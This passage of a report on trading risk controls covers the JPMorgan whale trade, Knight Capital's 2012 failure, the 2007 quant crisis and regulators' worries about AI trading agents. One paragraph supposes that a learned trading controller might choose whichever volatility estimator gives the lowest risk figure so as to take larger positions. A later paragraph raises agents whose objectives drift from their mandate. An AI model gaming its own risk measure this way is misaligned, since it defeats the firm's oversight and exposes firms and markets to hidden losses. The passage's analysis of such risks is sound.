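Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that these detailed findings come from only 105 full responses and describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The questions about agents may also miss older kinds of learning system. A firm could report that no agent executes its trades and still use a machine-learning model inside an ordinary trading algorithm.

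The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relays a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself. This is compatible with JPMorgan's earlier use of LOXM if "trading decisions" means what to buy and sell, not how to place an order.

In the AFM's 2025 survey, 35% of firms had no technical or procedural controls on their employees' use of AI tools, though the survey covered all kinds of firms, including many that don't run trading algorithms. EU rules require firms that do run them to assess their algorithms and trading controls every year, and the AFM announced in April 2026 that it would request validation reports from a number of firms. In the same month it warned that AI trading systems can contribute to manipulation without explicit coordination, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator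 AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026). The warning is consistent with the simulations in section 7, but it is not a finding that a live system has done this.

### A risk measure that fell while positions grew

Supervisors and investigators have documented some failures of trading limits in far more detail than they have documented any learned system. Two cases from 2012 are especially useful, though neither involved a learned controller. People chose the trades in the first, and a faulty fixed program sent the orders in the second.

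The first case arose in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits. A US Senate subcommittee examined the case in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The office held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. In December 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the regulatory measure that determines how much capital a bank must hold.

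The usual way to reduce risk-weighted assets is to sell risky assets. According to the subcommittee, the traders instead bought more derivatives to offset the ones they held. The portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter of 2012. The strategy increased risk-weighted assets instead of reducing them as intended, and the portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion.

The value-at-risk limit failed for a different reason. In January 2012 the office exceeded its own limit and pushed the whole bank above its limit for several days. The bank temporarily raised the bank-wide limit, then adopted a new model developed by the office, which cut the office's measured value at risk by about half. The bank later found errors in how the office had implemented the model, and withdrew it in May. The subcommittee also counted more than 330 breaches of the office's various risk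 limits in the first four months of the year, so there were warnings from several other measures.

If a new model halves the measured risk of every position, an unchanged limit allows positions twice as large. A learned controller could exploit this if it could influence its own risk estimate. The system that Pu and Zhou tested (section 3), for example, chooses between several volatility estimators. If its reward favoured larger positions, it might learn to choose whichever estimator gave the lowest figure. The JPMorgan case shows why the people or programs that take risk shouldn't also choose how to measure it, though it isn't evidence that a controller would behave this way. Even a correct value-at-risk figure would not have shown how large the worst losses could be, as section 4 explained.

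### A limit that was not connected to the orders

Knight Capital, a US broker, had a position limit that did not constrain the system that sent its orders to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the failure in its 2013 order against the firm. On 1 August 2012, Knight began using new software on that system, but a technician had not installed it on one of the eight servers. An old program on that server started running again. It no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

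In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight bought a net total of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, sold a net total of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, and lost more than $460 million.

The account that received these positions had a gross limit of $2 million. The SEC found that Knight had not linked this limit to any automatic control on orders, or tied its pre-trade controls to the firm's capital threshold. Knight relied on people to notice problems using its main monitoring tool. Staff then removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program there too and made the problem worse.

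The gross position reached roughly $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's limit. It grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have stopped the orders almost immediately. Long and short positions nearly cancelled, leaving a net exposure of only about $350 million, so a limit on net exposure alone would have taken effect much later.

The fault lay in the software that sent the orders, so no penalty in a training objective could have prevented this loss. A learned controller would depend on the same kind of software. Its simulator might enforce a position limit perfectly while the live system displayed the limit without enforcing it. The firm therefore has to test the limit in the live order system, including with orders that the controller would never generate itself.

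### When many funds share a limit

A risk limit that works as designed for one fund can increase the losses of others. In August 2007, several quantitative stock funds lost heavily within a few days, although the wider market moved much less. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, reconstructed the episode by simulating a simple strategy that buys the previous day's losing stocks and sells its winners. The strategy lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on 7, 8 and 9 August, then gained 5.92% on 10 August.

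Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds sold their holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash or reduce risk. These sales would have hurt other funds with similar positions, whose rules then forced them to sell too. The quick rebound fits this explanation, since prices pushed down by forced sales tend to recover when the sales stop. But Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' holdings, so their explanation is an inference.

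Funds often borrowed money to magnify such returns. At four times the simulated returns, an account would have been down 15.4% after the second day and 25.1% after the third. If it had held its positions through 10 August, it would have ended 7.4% below its starting value. Selling everything after the second day to comply with a 15% drawdown limit would have avoided the third day's loss but missed the recovery. The sales would also have pushed prices further against funds still holding those positions.

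The cushion rule from section 2 has the same effect. Suppose 20 funds each have $100 million, a floor of $80 million and $60 million in the same shares, and every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. After the shares fall 10%, each fund's cushion is $14 million. With a multiple of 3, each fund must cut its shares from $54 million to $42 million, so it sells $12 million. One fund's sale alone would lower the price by 0.12%, but all 20 together lower it by 2.4%, which shrinks their cushions and forces more sales. By the time the selling stops, it has lowered the price by 2.9% in total, and each fund has lost about $1.2 million more on the shares it kept.

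No single fund can solve this problem by ignoring its rule. A fund that kept its whole position while the other 19 sold would lose about $1.5 million. A backtest of one fund would not show these extra losses.

### Drifting objectives and stopping the whole market

The Bank of England is concerned that AI agents could react in similar ways. In April 2026 it was testing whether their herding might deepen a sell-off (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). On 30 June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

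She is concerned that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could make a stressed market more volatile, especially if their objectives drift from their original goals or from public policy. She presented this as a risk to prepare for, not one the Bank had observed in live trading. A controller can also stray from its mandate even if its formula does not change, as section 2 showed for a fixed drawdown penalty in a changed market.

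The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements to simulate which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden raised the possibility of including public policy objectives in what agents maximise. She did not propose a formula, which would be difficult to write. For example, a penalty for selling into a falling market would conflict with a drawdown limit that requires the fund to sell. The controller also lacks data on how many other funds hold the same shares.

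Breeden also asked whether markets need guardrails, like circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. Such a stop would need the right trigger, because one based on a stock index would have missed the quantitative funds' losses in the week of 7 August 2007. US exchanges now halt all stock trading when the main index falls by 7% in a day, but its largest daily fall that week was about 3%. The funds' long and short positions were moving against each other while the market as a whole stayed fairly steady. A kill switch at Knight Capital, by contrast, would have needed to stop only one firm.

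Human approval of every action is an unlikely alternative. Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee everything an agent does, and Knight's staff made the problem worse when they intervened. Even so, human traders expect to keep their role for some time, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships (St. Clair, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, November 2026). Traders have an interest in believing that their jobs are safe, but the British survey also found that few firms plan to let agents execute trades. The traders' doubts are about agents that would replace them, whereas execution systems such as Aiden have been choosing how to place clients' orders since 2020.
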